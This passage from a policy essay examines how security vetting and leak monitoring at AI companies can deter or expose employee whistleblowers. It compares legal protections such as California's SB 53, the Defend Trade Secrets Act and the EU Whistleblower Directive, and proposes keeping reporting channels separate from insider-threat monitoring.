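The surveys concern professors who feared prison over errors on grant forms. An AI company that vets its staff can dismiss them but can't prosecute them, and its researchers don't depend on federal grants. They are also better paid and can change employers without changing countries, as Yao did, so the share who leave the United States would probably be lower than the surveys imply. The finding about fear applies better to AI researchers, especially if the government does the vetting. An employee who remembers the China Initiative may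 doubt that a conversation about threatened relatives will stay within the company, particularly if the company sends names to the FBI.

Companies also compete for a small number of researchers. If even 5% of a company's 1,140 China-educated researchers left because of a new vetting scheme, it would lose 57 people, many more than the spies it could hope to find.

### How monitoring for leaks affects whistleblowers

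An employee gathering evidence to report a danger may behave exactly as a thief would. Suppose an engineer believes her company is hiding bad test results from regulators. She searches for reports outside her own project, saves a dozen of them late at night, and writes to someone outside the company. An effective monitoring system will flag all three steps. If the investigators report to the executives she is accusing, the company may learn of her complaint before the regulator does.

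Monitoring can also deter people from speaking up, even if it never catches anyone. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about its model tests did so by email, so the company could see who they were. Others may have had the same worry and decided not to write it down.

Under exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024, departing employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after Vox reported them. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to allow anonymous reports to their boards, regulators and independent experts. The signatories accepted that companies have trade secrets to protect, and asked for the right to go public only while no adequate reporting channel exists.

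#### What the law protects

California's SB 53 is the most specific American law on whistleblowing at AI developers. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing covered employees for reporting, or silencing them by contract, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53. This second protection may be more useful. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report that the company skipped a promised test without having to predict a catastrophe.

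Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who overhears something alarming, a contractor who rates answers and an outside tester all have to rely on other laws.

| Law | Whom it protects | Where they can report | Main gap |
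|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on serious safety risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Other staff, contractors and outside testers |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Government agencies, managers, internal investigators | Dangers that break no law |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (federal) | Anyone, including contractors | Officials and lawyers, in confidence | Doesn't prevent dismissal |
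| EU Whistleblower Directive | Staff, contractors and job applicants | Internal channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Covers only breaches of certain EU laws |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act is the most relevant law for someone who takes documents. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer with a dozen test reports would have a good claim to this immunity. Her claim would be weaker if she had copied the whole repository to be safe, and she would have none under this law if she sent the reports to a journalist. The EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

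None of these laws stops a company from monitoring its own computers. California's privacy law requires large employers to tell staff what personal data they collect and why, and lets employees ask for a copy. These disclosures may reveal that the company reads messages, but the law doesn't require it to stop.

#### Keeping the two apart

Executive Order 13587, which requires the American government's insider-threat programmes, also forbids them to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. An AI company could adopt the same rule, but would need to build it into its systems, because a download doesn't show what the employee intends to do with the file.

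An outside law firm or ombudsman should run the company's whistleblowing channel on separate systems, because anonymity offers little protection if the company's logs record who opened the reporting page. The company should also set its monitoring to ignore messages to a short list of regulators. This would help a spy very little, since sending secrets to the California attorney general doesn't get them to a foreign intelligence service.

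Investigators also need limits. They could see a code number in place of a name until a second person, outside the accused manager's chain of command, agrees that the evidence justifies identifying the employee. The company should log every search they make so that the board can later check whether someone used the security team to hunt for a critic. In an emergency, such as a large transfer of model weights, software can block the transfer at once without revealing the employee's name to anyone.

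Documents are the hardest part, because a regulator may need to see them, but the company can't control who sees a file once it leaves the building. The engineer could give the regulator a list of titles and dates, and an official could then demand the reports from the company or read them on site. She would never have to copy anything, so she wouldn't trigger a monitor that flags someone for copying a dozen reports. This works only if the company can't alter or delete the reports in the meantime, so the company would need the kind of uneditable log that RAND already recommends for access to model weights.
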